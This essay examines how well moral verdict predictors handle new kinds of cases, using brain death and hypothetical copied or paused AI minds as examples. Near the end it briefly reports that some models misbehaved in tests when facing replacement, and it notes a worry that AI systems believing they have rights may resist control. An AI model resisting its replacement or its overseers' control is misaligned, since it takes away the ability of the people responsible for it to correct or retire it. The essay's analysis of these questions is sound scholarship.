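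GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating to campaigning for wrongfully convicted prisoners and campaigning for rightfully convicted ones. A model whose ratings change so little might do very well on an invariance test, and a system that answered "It's wrong" to everything would get a perfect score. In the MORPH-1K paper, Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could list the same generic features every time and appear perfectly stable with no sensitivity at all.

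They answer that other studies have already shown models doing well on clear cases. If a model finds the right features in the clear version, and its list doesn't change in the noisy version, it has found the right features there too. The reasoning is valid, but those studies used other cases and mostly older models, so people still need to check the lists for a sample of the 1,000 clear cases.

Whether a verdict predictor should pass an invariance test depends on whether people's own verdicts change with irrelevant details. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the noise of a lawnmower made people less helpful and pleasant smells in a shopping mall made them more so. Critics dispute some research of this kind, but people's verdicts on trolley cases also seem to depend on which case they have just read. If people judge more harshly after reading about a foul smell, a system that predicts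 their verdicts perfectly will also give harsher verdicts, but a system meant to give good advice should not. None of these experiments collected people's verdicts on the same cases with the same distractions.

### Cases that a model has written

A model can easily write many unpublished test cases, but it is unclear how new they can be. Claude did worse than people on the twelve vignettes that GPT-4o rewrote, but GPT-4o did not. With only twelve cases this could easily be a coincidence, but a model may be better at picking out what matters in prose it has written. GPT-5.4 showed no obvious advantage of this kind on MORPH-1K, where its average similarity of 0.83 was slightly below that of most of the other models.

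A deeper worry is that a model tends to write what its training makes likely. The Patel story is almost certainly not in anyone's training data word for word, but stories about families who disagree over caring for elderly parents certainly are. The researchers made familiar stories more likely by telling GPT-5.4 to use everyday settings and avoid anything far-fetched. They also combined themes from different areas of morality, so some of the cases may be new combinations of familiar features, but none is likely to be of a new kind.

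People could write stranger cases or ask a model for them, but an invariance test needs an edit that everyone can see is irrelevant. Such an edit is easy to find in a story about a family meeting, where one could add that the chairs creak, but much harder to find in a story where Annie's avatar messages her daughter against her wishes. Suppose one version says that the avatar learned Annie's values from her diaries, and another says that it learned them by watching her for a year. We would need to know what makes a decision Annie's own before we could call that edit irrelevant and fault a model for responding to it.

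## Brain death: when an ordinary moral concept splits

New kinds of test cases are hard to write, but medicine produced one by accident in the mid-twentieth century. Until then, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function all ended within minutes of one another, whichever stopped first. Mechanical ventilators changed this. The heart can beat without signals from the brain as long as it gets oxygen, so a ventilator can keep it beating in someone whose brain has permanently stopped working. Such a patient is warm and has a pulse, but will never wake up or breathe unaided.

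Many moral verdicts depend on whether someone is dead, even though "dead" isn't a moral word in the way that "cruel" is. Transplant surgeons, for example, follow the *dead donor rule*, which forbids them to cause a donor's death by removing vital organs. With the proper consent, a surgeon may take the heart of the patient on the ventilator if she is dead, but not if she is alive, because removing it would kill her.

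### The Harvard committee's proposal

In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a Harvard Medical School committee proposed irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death" and gave two reasons for needing one. Patients whose hearts keep beating after their brains have stopped working are a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on people who need the beds, and "obsolete criteria" for death can lead to controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

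A patient who meets the committee's criteria doesn't respond even to intense pain, makes no movements, has no reflexes, and doesn't try to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helps confirm the diagnosis. Doctors have to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They should then declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off while the patient was still legally alive.

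American courts had indeed taken the opposite view. The committee describes an Arkansas case from 1958, in which a car accident killed a man at the scene and left his wife in a coma until she died 17 days later. Somebody argued in court that the couple had died together, since both had lost their "power to will" at the same instant. The court dismissed this, and took it as settled that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead." (Nobody had examined her as the committee later recommended, so she may not have met its criteria.)

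Time reported in 1968 that the World Medical Association, meeting in Sydney, could not agree on a precise definition of death but adopted guidelines remarkably like Harvard's. As in the trolley experiments, people found it easier to agree on verdicts than on what justified them.

### Different laws for the same patient

In 1980 the United States got a model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which most states enacted with few changes. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" (quoted in Bernat, 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*).

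Britain's standard is the death of the brainstem, which controls breathing and the capacity for consciousness. The two standards nearly always give the same result, but they can differ when the brainstem dies but the rest of the brain survives. India also uses brainstem death. According to *Centre Asks States To Ensure Uniform Brain Stem Death Certification Guidelines* (Mehta, 2026), four doctors there certify it after two sets of tests, six hours apart for adults.

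New Jersey lets people with a religious objection opt out of being declared dead by brain criteria. Jahi McMath was 13 when doctors in California declared her brain dead in December 2013, after complications from throat surgery. California issued a death certificate, but her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until 2018 and then received a second death certificate. For more than four years she was legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey. The neurologist Alan Shewmon later argued, from videos, that she had begun to respond to commands. If he was right, she no longer met the criteria for brain death, and her case is not a clear example of a heartbeat without brain function.

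The American statute also has a problem with its wording. It requires the loss of "all functions" of the brain, but up to half of the patients who pass the standard bedside tests for brain death still have some function in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps regulate the body's water. In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began work on a revision. Bernat, who took part as an observer, reports that its committees agreed on the general principle that the law should change when it diverges from accepted medical practice.

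One draft would have replaced the whole-brain standard with permanent coma, loss of brainstem reflexes and loss of spontaneous breathing. NCBC and USCCB (2023), a Catholic bioethics centre and the US bishops' conference, objected that this would count "partial brain death" as death. Others wanted every state to let families opt out. The neurologist Ariane Lewis explains in Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer* that the Uniform Law Commission paused the work in the fall of 2023 because it feared that such diverse views would keep states from adopting any revision. Its *Drafting Committees* page still lists the project as inactive. The disputes continue, and Ma (2026) reports in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* that the parents of a two-year-old sued a hospital to stop it from even testing whether she was brain dead.

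### What the public and neurologists think

Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025), in *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, showed 1,386 American adults a short educational video and then described a brain-dead patient whose family insisted that death comes only when the heart stops. Most (81.1%) correctly answered that the patient was legally dead, but 41.9% thought the hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejected the diagnosis. Neither figure measures how many believed the patient was dead, because the first question was about the law, and someone can believe that a patient is dead and still think the family should decide about treatment.

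*A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes an earlier survey that asked more directly. In 2004, 86.2% of 1,351 Ohio residents regarded a brain-dead patient as dead, but 57.2% said the same of a patient in a coma, and 34% of one in a vegetative state, who is legally alive everywhere. Some respondents probably didn't understand the terms, and others may have thought that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost. In a Brazilian study, 77% of hospital patients did not think of brain death as death.

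Neurologists apply the standard with confidence, but don't agree on why it is right. In *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, Joffe, Anton and colleagues (2012) analysed 192 replies, a response rate of about 40%. Only 3% were uncomfortable diagnosing death in this way. The official rationale is that without the brain, the body is no longer an integrated organism, and 27% accepted this as a reason. More (48%) chose the loss of consciousness, personhood or the soul, which seems to imply that permanently vegetative patients are dead too. When asked whether brain death and cardiac death are the same state, 54% said no. Some may have meant only that the two conditions differ physically, although the question defined "the same state" as both being death of the patient.

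### Why a million old cases don't help

Suppose a team in 1940 had trained a system to predict whether a person is alive, with the label 1 for alive and 0 for dead. Its score is *w*₁*h* + *w*₂*b*, where *h* is 1 if the heart is beating and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is 1 if the brain is functioning and 0 if it isn't.

Ignore for now the few minutes in which one organ outlasts the other, so that *h* = *b* in every past case. Each living person then requires that *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. The dead add nothing, because their score is 0 whatever the weights are. Many pairs of weights therefore fit all the data perfectly:

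| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Heart and brain both working | Neither working | Heart beating, no brain function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The patient on the ventilator has *h* = 1 and *b* = 0, so her score is *w*₁, which can be anything from 0 to 1 if neither weight is negative. A million more old cases wouldn't narrow this range, because they would only require the weights to add up to 1 again. Every predictor in the table would also get every case right in a test set held back from the old cases.

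A real fitting procedure would still produce some pair of weights. A common one changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the feature. Since *h* and *b* are always equal, both weights change by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them never changes. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5. If *w*₁ starts at 0.6 and *w*₂ at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. The verdict on the new patient then depends on the starting weights the team happened to choose.

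The prediction also depends on how the team describes its cases. If the team records the pulse as a third feature, and all three weights start at 0, each ends at 1/3. The patient on the ventilator has a heartbeat and a pulse, so she scores 2/3. The prediction now leans towards "alive" because the team recorded nearly the same fact twice.

A person's brain can outlast her heart by a few minutes, a case left out so far, which gives *h* = 0 and *b* = 1. Suppose people called her dead at that point. If the predictor only adds the separate effects of heart and brain, *w*₂ must be 0, so *w*₁ is 1 and the patient on the ventilator is alive. But if the predictor also has a third weight, *w*₃, that applies only when both organs work, the data require only that *w*₂ = 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₃ = 1. "Alive if the heart beats" (*w*₁ = 1) and "alive only if both work" (*w*₃ = 1) both satisfy this, and they disagree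 about the patient.

A language model would have an advantage over the simple predictor because it would have much more than two features to work with. A model trained on everything written before 1950 would have learned from opinions about souls, beheadings and people who never woke up, and it might have forecast fairly well what a committee of doctors would say. But most of what people wrote about the dead described bodies that were cold and still as well as unconscious, so the text would have supported more than one answer.

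A single case of the new kind labelled "dead" would fix *w*₁ at 0 in the additive predictor. But it is unclear whether anyone in 1968 could justifiably have said that this label was correct.

### McDowell's dilemma about hard cases

If no argument can settle whether the patient is dead, this is one of McDowell's hard cases. He describes a dilemma that many people feel in such cases. Either someone who insists that the patient is dead is relying on a formula she hasn't managed to put into words, and spelling it out would settle the matter, or there is no such formula. If there is none, she is wrong to think she is applying the old concept correctly, and is instead making a creative decision about what to say.

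If there was a hidden formula, the correct label existed before the first ventilator, and the 1940 predictor was either right or wrong. A doctor of the time might have found the formula by thinking about imaginary cases. For example, if she was sure that a headless body would be dead even if a machine kept its heart beating, she was already giving the heart less weight than her textbooks did. If there was no formula, the predictor had no correct label to match until somebody chose one.

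McDowell rejects the dilemma because it assumes that only a formula can make the application of a concept correct. Even "add 2" guides people only because they share a form of life, yet nobody concludes that writing 1002 after 1000 is a mere decision. So the lack of a formula doesn't show that there is nothing to get right about the patient. Someone who ends an argument with "But don't you see?" may be seeing something that is there. She may also be able to persuade others by explaining the point of the concept, even though she can't prove that she is right.

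This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "no formula" means "no right answer". But it doesn't show that there is a right answer about the patient on the ventilator. It is also unclear whose perception to trust. A nurse washing the patient's warm body may see her as alive, while a neurologist who has just tested the patient's reflexes may see her as dead. Both learned the word "dead" in a world where nobody had to choose between heart and brain. Explaining the purpose of the concept may not help either, because it has several. People use it to decide when to stop treatment, when to mourn, when a widow may remarry and when a surgeon may take a heart, and the ventilator separated some of these purposes.

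### Open texture and indeterminate answers

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann would have accepted that there was no correct label. *Open Texture* summarizes his argument that no set of rules can determine how to apply an empirical term in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all. One of his examples is a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is one. If "dead" is open-textured in this way, then calling a brain-dead patient either "dead" or "alive" would have been consistent with how people used those words before ventilators, and it would be unfair to mark the 1940 predictor wrong for either answer.

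*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. People once had no reliable way to tell some minerals from gold, but that didn't make those minerals borderline gold. Likewise, nobody had considered the case of ventilators before they existed, but it takes a further argument to show that the meaning of "death" left the case open.

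Moral questions might be indeterminate too. Perhaps there is no fact about whether taking this patient's heart would be killing. The correct label would then be "no settled answer", which a score of 0.5 doesn't express. A predictor could output 0.5 because it is unsure which answer is right or because people are evenly divided, and both can happen when the question has a definite answer.

Some verdicts about the patient may be clear even if it is indeterminate whether she is dead. The Harvard committee cites a 1957 address in which Pope Pius XII left doctors to determine the moment of death, but held that they need not continue extraordinary treatment indefinitely in hopeless cases. On that view, doctors could turn off the ventilator whether or not she was already dead. So the committee didn't strictly need a new definition of death to address its worry about burdens on families and hospitals,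 but it did need one to address its worry about obtaining organs for transplant, as long as surgeons kept to the dead donor rule.

### Changing the concept for a purpose

Some philosophers think technology can change moral concepts. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Moral Certainty*, Hermann (2023) argues that new technologies can unsettle things that morally competent people have taken for granted, and expects care robots to challenge the meaning of "good care". Brain death would be an example from medicine. The old concept of death worked well while heart and brain failed together. Once they could fail separately, people replaced it with one that suited hospitals and transplant surgeons better.

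On this account, "alive" was the correct label in Arkansas in 1958, and "dead" became correct once doctors and legislators adopted the new standard. This is concept shift, so a predictor trained on the old verdicts would have been out of date but not mistaken. Past verdicts also could not have shown whether the change was good. That depends on whether it helps patients who need organs, whether it is fair to families like the McMaths, and whether people can still trust their doctors.

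### Discovery or decision

The committee's practical motives are weak evidence that it made a decision rather than a discovery. Geologists look for oil for practical reasons too, because people want it, but they still discover where it is.

Bernat describes the main argument that brain death was a discovery: death is the end of the organism as a whole, meaning the coordinated working of its parts, and losing the brain ends this even if machines keep some organs going. This can be checked against what brain-dead bodies do, and Joffe and colleagues cite reports that such bodies have healed wounds, fought infections and carried pregnancies. Shewmon (1997) concluded that brain-dead patients whose other organs are intact are not yet dead, but fatally injured and in a deep coma. Defenders of brain death mostly accept these facts but deny that such functions amount to the organism as a whole. Since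 both sides know the same facts and disagree about which ones count, more physiology is unlikely to settle the matter, and treating brain death as death looks more like a decision than a discovery.

The response to the findings about the hypothalamus also suggests that lawmakers were deciding what to count as death. Up to half of brain-dead patients didn't fit the statute. If lawmakers had thought the statute described what death *is*, this would have alarmed them, because those patients might have been alive. Instead, they proposed to change the statute. A defender can plausibly answer that the hypothalamus's role in regulating water is too minor to matter, but she then needs a reason for calling it minor beyond what neurologists already do.

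Nair-Collins and Gerend (2015), in *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation*, tested whether people's moral views affect whom they call dead. They told 219 Americans about John, who is permanently unconscious and can't breathe without a machine. In one version, John had signed a donor card and a surgeon removes his organs with the family's permission. In the other, a surgeon who hates the family's race and religion takes them against John's written wishes. John's physical condition is the same in both versions, but 69% said he was already dead in the first and only 34% in the second. With a different story and 267 other people, the figures were 54% and 35%.

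One explanation is that death is partly a moral concept and people were applying it properly. Nair-Collins and Gerend also consider the possibility that people wanted to blame the surgeon and adjusted the facts to fit. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to say that a speeding driver caused an accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that the cause of a crash is a matter of decision. So the result gives reason to doubt that lay verdicts about death are correct labels, but it doesn't show that there are no correct labels.

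There would be better evidence that brain death was a discovery if doctors with nothing to gain, in a country with no transplants and plenty of hospital beds, had drawn the same line for their own reasons. Growing agreement among people as they learn more would also favour discovery. *The impact of clinical education on knowledge and attitudes towards brain death* offers a small test of this. It found that 50.7% of Polish medical students in clinical training equated brain death with cardiopulmonary death, compared with 37.2% of those who hadn't started it. The difference was not statistically significant, and students may also learn to repeat what their teachers believe. Researchers could also ask people about the woman in Arkansas, supposing that she had met the Harvard criteria. People who think brain death was a discovery should say that the court made a mistake about her, while those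 who think it was a decision should say that she was alive by the standard of her time.

### Restarting the blood but not the brain

Surgeons have since separated these features in another way. In *normothermic regional perfusion*, doctors declare a donor dead because her circulation has stopped. Surgeons then restart it to keep her organs healthy, while blocking blood flow to her brain. In one form of the procedure, her heart beats again. HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, a letter from the president of the US transplant network, advises surgeons to cut the arteries that lead to the brain and let them drain. It also tells them not to use paralysing drugs, which could hide signs of life.

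The American statute requires that circulation stop *irreversibly*, but in this procedure surgeons restart it. Bernat distinguishes this from stopping *permanently*, which means that the function won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. The director of the commission that endorsed the statute told him that its members had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". Even on that reading, it isn't obvious that the donor meets the requirement, since surgeons do restart her circulation, though not to her brain. The network's ethics committee (OPTN, 2023) found serious concerns that the procedure breaks the dead donor rule, and *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) reports that bioethicists still have troubling questions about it despite new guidelines.

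A predictor trained on brain-death verdicts since 1968 would have learned that a patient with a beating heart (*h* = 1) and no brain function (*b* = 0) is dead. A donor whose heart has restarted has the same two values, so the predictor would confidently label her dead too. Neither feature records that surgeons cut off the blood to her brain.

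## Copied and paused minds: cases that advanced AI would create

The ventilator split the concept of death because it could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, when previously the two had always stopped together. Software that mattered morally would split several concepts at once, because its owners could copy, stop and restart it like any other program.

Suppose an AI system called Iris matters morally as much as a person does. On Monday, Iris promises a historian an index to her book by Friday. On Tuesday, the company that runs Iris makes a thousand copies, and all 1,001 programs remember making the promise. Each spends the day on a different job. On Wednesday, the company pauses them all. On Thursday, it picks 900 at random, deletes them and restarts the other 101.

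People have many settled moral verdicts about voting, promising, punishing and killing, but these concern people who each had one body and could not be restored from a backup.

### One Iris or 1,001

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans him on Earth without destroying his brain or body and builds an exact replica of him on Mars. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri quote his reason for thinking the replica is somebody else, which is that it feels nothing when he pinches himself.

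*Fission* is a harder case, in which surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body and both patients wake up remembering his life. If he is the same person as each of them, they must be the same person as each other, yet one could be asleep while the other is playing chess. Nothing favours one patient over the other either, so Parfit concluded that the man is neither of them. He also thought that this would be nothing like ordinary death, since the man's memories and plans continue in both patients. Normally, someone whose memories and plans continue is still the same person, but Parfit argued that when they continue in someone else, being the same person isn't what matters.

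*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the old one. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If that is right, hurting all 1,001 programs is about 1,001 times as bad as hurting one, however many people they are. So some moral questions about Iris can be answered without counting persons. Elections are harder because each person gets one vote, so the number of persons matters.

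### Votes, debts and punishments

If each program had a vote, Iris could have one vote one day and outvote a village of a thousand people the next. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could duplicate themselves at will. They think we would probably change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most clones. For example, people who made duplicates might have to share one vote with them.

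That works well for a politician who clones herself the night before an election, but less well for Iris, because the company decided to make the copies and has no vote to share. If each of the 1,001 programs gets 1/1,001 of a vote, Iris loses nearly all its influence because of something the company did. And if the copies live apart for twenty years, they may differ as much as sisters do, and nobody thinks sisters should share a vote. Bostrom and Shulman accept that two minds may have equal moral status and still deserve different political rights, since otherwise people would have a strong incentive to mass-produce supporters. This is a sensible reason, but it concerns how to keep elections workable rather than how many people there are.

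The promise is easier. The historian wants only one index, and the law already has a model for this in joint debts, where a lender can collect the full amount from any borrower, but only once. Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar view by comparing copies with the stages of one person's life. We hold a woman of fifty to what she signed at forty, so closely related copies might likewise share responsibilities, property and reputation. But the comparison doesn't settle which copy has to do the work, and if each assumes that another will, the historian gets no index.

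Punishment is harder to divide. If one copy steals on Tuesday afternoon, it seems unfair to punish the others, who had no part in it. But if Iris stole on Monday, before the copying, every copy remembers doing it, and none has a better claim to innocence than the rest. Locking up each of them for a year would impose 1,001 years of punishment for one theft. Locking up one at random would be proportionate, but the other 1,000 would get away with something they remember doing. Prison might not deter them anyway. Bostrom and Shulman point out that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal wouldn't fear individual punishment, and suggest that the law might have to target the group's goal or whoever created it.

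### Pausing, deleting and consent

Pausing Iris for an hour seems no worse than a dreamless sleep, but a pause that never ends is different. Bernat's distinction between functions that stop irreversibly and functions that stop permanently, which doctors use for organ donors, applies here too. If the company could restart Iris but never will, Iris has stopped permanently but not irreversibly. If permanent stopping is enough for death, whether Iris is dead depends on the company's plans, and a board decision could change the answer without changing anything in the computer.

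Deleting a day-old copy of Iris destroys one day's memories, although it looks more like killing. Everything up to Monday carries on in the other programs. If the company had never copied Iris and had restored it on Wednesday from Monday's backup, Iris would also have lost a day's memories, which is bad but far less bad than death. It is hard to see why the deletion would be a death if the restoration isn't.

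The best reply is that each deleted copy had a future of its own. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could produce huge numbers of psychologically mature minds that are only days old, since a company can instantly replace a deleted mind with the newest version. If dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived long, each of the 900 suffers that loss. This reply gets stronger as the copies become less alike. After ten years, the survival of another copy would be about as much comfort as the survival of a twin. I doubt that deletion changes from forgetting to killing on any particular day, though a law would need a specific cutoff.

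Iris's consent in advance might not settle the matter. Suppose that on Monday it agreed to the copying and to the deletion of 900 programs. A patient who consents to surgery is the one who goes through it, and she can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. On Thursday, the 900 all remember consenting, but so do the 101 that will be kept. Any of the 900 might want to withdraw consent, but they can't say so because the company has paused them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind approve or veto later changes to it, but Monday's Iris would be deciding for copies that have more to lose than it had.

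Even consent that is clearly Iris's own may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman worry that developers could design minds to agree, or that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A human who will accept any working conditions is only one worker, but she could become the whole workforce if employers can copy her.

### What people say when a person divides

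Many philosophers have assumed that the ordinary concept of a person rules out being in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this by telling 100 Americans about a man named Derek, who steps into a teleporter on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Of the people who read about two figures, 70% said Derek hugged both women. When asked where Derek was at the end, though, only 56% ticked both planets, so at least 14% said he hugged both women without placing him on both planets. In a second experiment, where each half of Derek's brain went into a new body, 73% said he hugged both.

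This is good evidence that ordinary thought doesn't follow a strict one-place rule. It is weaker evidence about copies that live apart for years, although Weaver and Turri report the same pattern when the figures stayed apart for up to a week. The majority's answer is also inconsistent with the reasoning about identity that led Parfit to say "neither". Perhaps people were using "Derek" loosely, as someone might say that the same film is showing in two cinemas.

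People agree less about debts. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) asked 300 Americans to consider a case in which surgeons swap Jane's brain with Anne's after a car crash. Jane owed $2,000, and participants decided which bank account the money should come from. Of the 257 who thought somebody should pay, 50% took all the money from the account that went with Jane's body, 21% took it all from the one that went with her mind, and the rest split it. Whether the money was for a loan, a promise to a charity or a tax penalty made no detectable difference. Lawyers, accountants and bankers leaned more towards the body.

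Being a different person may not even cancel a debt. In another of Protzko and colleagues' experiments, people thought that a patient who lost her moral conscience after brain surgery had changed much more than one who forgot how to swim, but this had no detectable effect on whether they thought she had to repay a loan. Overall, 87% said that the patient had to repay it. A predictor that based its verdict about the loan on whether she was still the same person would include a step that people apparently skip.

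These stories are about humans, and none of them involves deleting anyone. They also leave out most of the background. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, explains that this worries particularists because, if reasons vary with context, a feature that matters in a sketchy imagined case may count differently in a real one. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* investigates whether people's inconsistent answers to such cases come from cognitive bias or from sensitivity to something real.

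People's answers about AI consciousness depend heavily on the question. The researcher Lucius Caviola says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of people who have never thought about the matter consider AI consciousness possible in principle. Yet TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 67% of 300 Americans attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. The samples and wording differ, but the two figures are unlikely to reflect the same stable opinion.

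In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), about 50 experts per question forecast how the public will judge digital minds. Their median forecasts were that 50% of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm and 30% would want them to have further civil rights. On protection from harm, the middle half of the forecasts spanned 33.5 percentage points, so the experts were far from agreeing on what a verdict predictor should output.

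A better test of language models would be to have them forecast people's answers to new questions about Iris before anyone polls the public. The questions should be new because models have probably read the published teleporter stories and their results. Researchers could vary how long the copies had been apart, from a minute to ten years, and whether any copy survived. A model that had learned how people think about death should predict the share who say "killing" in each version and how that share changes between versions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes a related proposal for AI clones of real people, splitting "is this the same person?" into three questions whose answers may depend on who is judging and for how long. This could show which question people were answering when they disagreed, though someone would still have to decide which one matters for a debt or a deletion.

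### Companies that have already decided

Nobody knows whether any existing AI system matters morally, but one developer has started making decisions in case some do. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

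Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, retiring on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model asked for a way to keep sharing its reflections, and the company gave it a newsletter. Paying users can still talk to it. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

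There was no close precedent for any of this. Hermann describes how ultrasound scans gave expectant parents a decision to make about what used to be fate, and cheap storage has done much the same for old software. But these decisions would be poor training labels for a predictor. Only one of Anthropic's four reasons for its policy is the welfare of the models, and Anthropic itself calls that reason the most speculative. The other three are that some users value old models, researchers can learn from them, and some models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A company that cared only about those three might also keep the weights. A predictor that learned "deletion is like killing" from this decision could therefore have learned the wrong lesson, just as old deaths couldn't show whether the heart or the brain mattered.

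The policy also wouldn't save Iris's copies. All copies of a model share the same weights, so the company could use them to recreate Monday's Iris, but it couldn't recover what each of the 900 copies did on Tuesday unless it had stored that separately. Bostrom and Shulman would ideally store the full state of every AI instance when it ends or, if that costs too much, enough information to reconstruct it exactly, including the user's keystrokes. They suggest that a storage budget of about 0.1% of the cost of running an AI might be reasonable.

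In October 2026 Anthropic went further and banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration and dark fiction. One could support the ban without thinking that Claude can suffer. Kant, for example, opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it makes people harder towards one another.

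According to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, enforcement relies mainly on Claude ending the conversation. Ending a conversation is like walking out of a room if the model as a whole is what matters. But if each conversation were a separate mind, ending it would protect that mind from abuse by stopping the mind itself.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), arguing that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness probably needs a living body. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so he argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty are a predictable result of training and "not evidence of anything".

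He is right that such statements are very weak evidence. Opus 3 came out almost two years before the document he criticizes, so that document can't be the source of its request for a newsletter, but the model had learned from human writing, where characters often want to be remembered. Anthropic itself warns that a model's answers in these interviews may be biased by their context. Claude may still matter morally, but asking it won't settle whether it does.

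Suleyman also has a practical objection, which is that a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. According to TechSpot, he later said that Microsoft would not adopt a similar policy while he was there. Anthropic also appeals to safety, but hopes that treating retirement gently will give models less reason to resist it. Experiments on trained models could help decide which of them is right about behaviour, but they would not show whether deleting the 900 copies was wrong. If Suleyman is right about consciousness, nothing like Iris exists today, and that question remains hypothetical.

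### Verdicts that models helped to form

The argument about circularity also applies, in a different way, to people's verdicts. Someone who doesn't know what to think about Iris may well ask a language model. If a survey company then asks for that person's opinion, the answer may come partly from the model.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this with two trolley dilemmas. They gave 767 Americans a statement written by ChatGPT, arguing for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's verdicts shifted towards whatever the statement recommended, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said it hadn't influenced them. Jakesch and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with 1,506 people, some of whom wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a writing assistant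 that favoured one side. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and their answers to a later survey.

Neither experiment used a new kind of case. People have probably thought less about deleting copied minds than about killing one person to save five, so advice might sway them more on the first question, though that would need testing.

A modest influence could be enough to corrupt a test. Suppose 60% of people would call the deletion of the 900 copies wrong if they thought about it alone, and a model calls it acceptable. If 20% of people on each side adopt the model's answer, the share who call it wrong falls to

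0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48.

The majority now agrees with the model. A test against majority verdicts would count the model's answer as correct, but would have counted it as wrong if people had not seen it. In this example, the majority changes if slightly more than one person in six follows the model. If developers then train the next version on the new verdicts, it will learn an answer that people took from the previous version.

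Models can influence the human verdicts used to check their predictions. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording people's verdicts before they see any advice and by comparing people randomly given different advice. These methods work for a single survey, but they can't remove what people have picked up from years of talking to models. Not all influence is bad, since people also learn about moral questions from teachers and friends. If a model gave someone a good argument she hadn't considered, her new verdict may be better than her old one, but it is no longer independent evidence that the model was right.

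### What a predictor could do about Iris

Suppose the company asks a verdict predictor on Wednesday night whether it may delete the 900 copies. The most modest response is to abstain and pass the question to people, which is surely better than a confident guess. The main difficulty is detecting that the case is new. The predictor trained on brain-death verdicts would have been confident about a case in which surgeons had restarted a donor's heart, because both features it used had familiar values. GPT-5 did little better in Dillion and colleagues' experiment, where its stated confidence was almost unrelated to its errors.

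If the predictor abstains, the company also still has to decide what to do. If it waits, the copies stay paused and the historian may not get her index by Friday. If the question is put to the public, opinion may split three ways, as it did over Jane's debt. The least risky course is probably to choose what people can still undo, which means pausing the copies rather than deleting them. But this assumes that a long pause does no serious harm, which was one of the questions.

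Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has proposed a more active response called *concept extrapolation*. When features that have always occurred together begin to appear separately, the system should work out several ways to extend the old concept and keep all of them as candidates. One test of the idea uses pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad", so a system could learn either to recognize smiles or to read the words. In other, unlabelled pictures, the words don't always match the faces. A good system should use these pictures to identify both possible concepts, then have people choose the one they meant.

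For Iris, "death" might mean that a program stops for good, or that nobody with its memories remains. Deleting the 900 copies is death only in the first sense, so the system would flag the conflict instead of picking an answer. Flagging such conflicts would also have helped the 1940 predictor with the patient on the ventilator.

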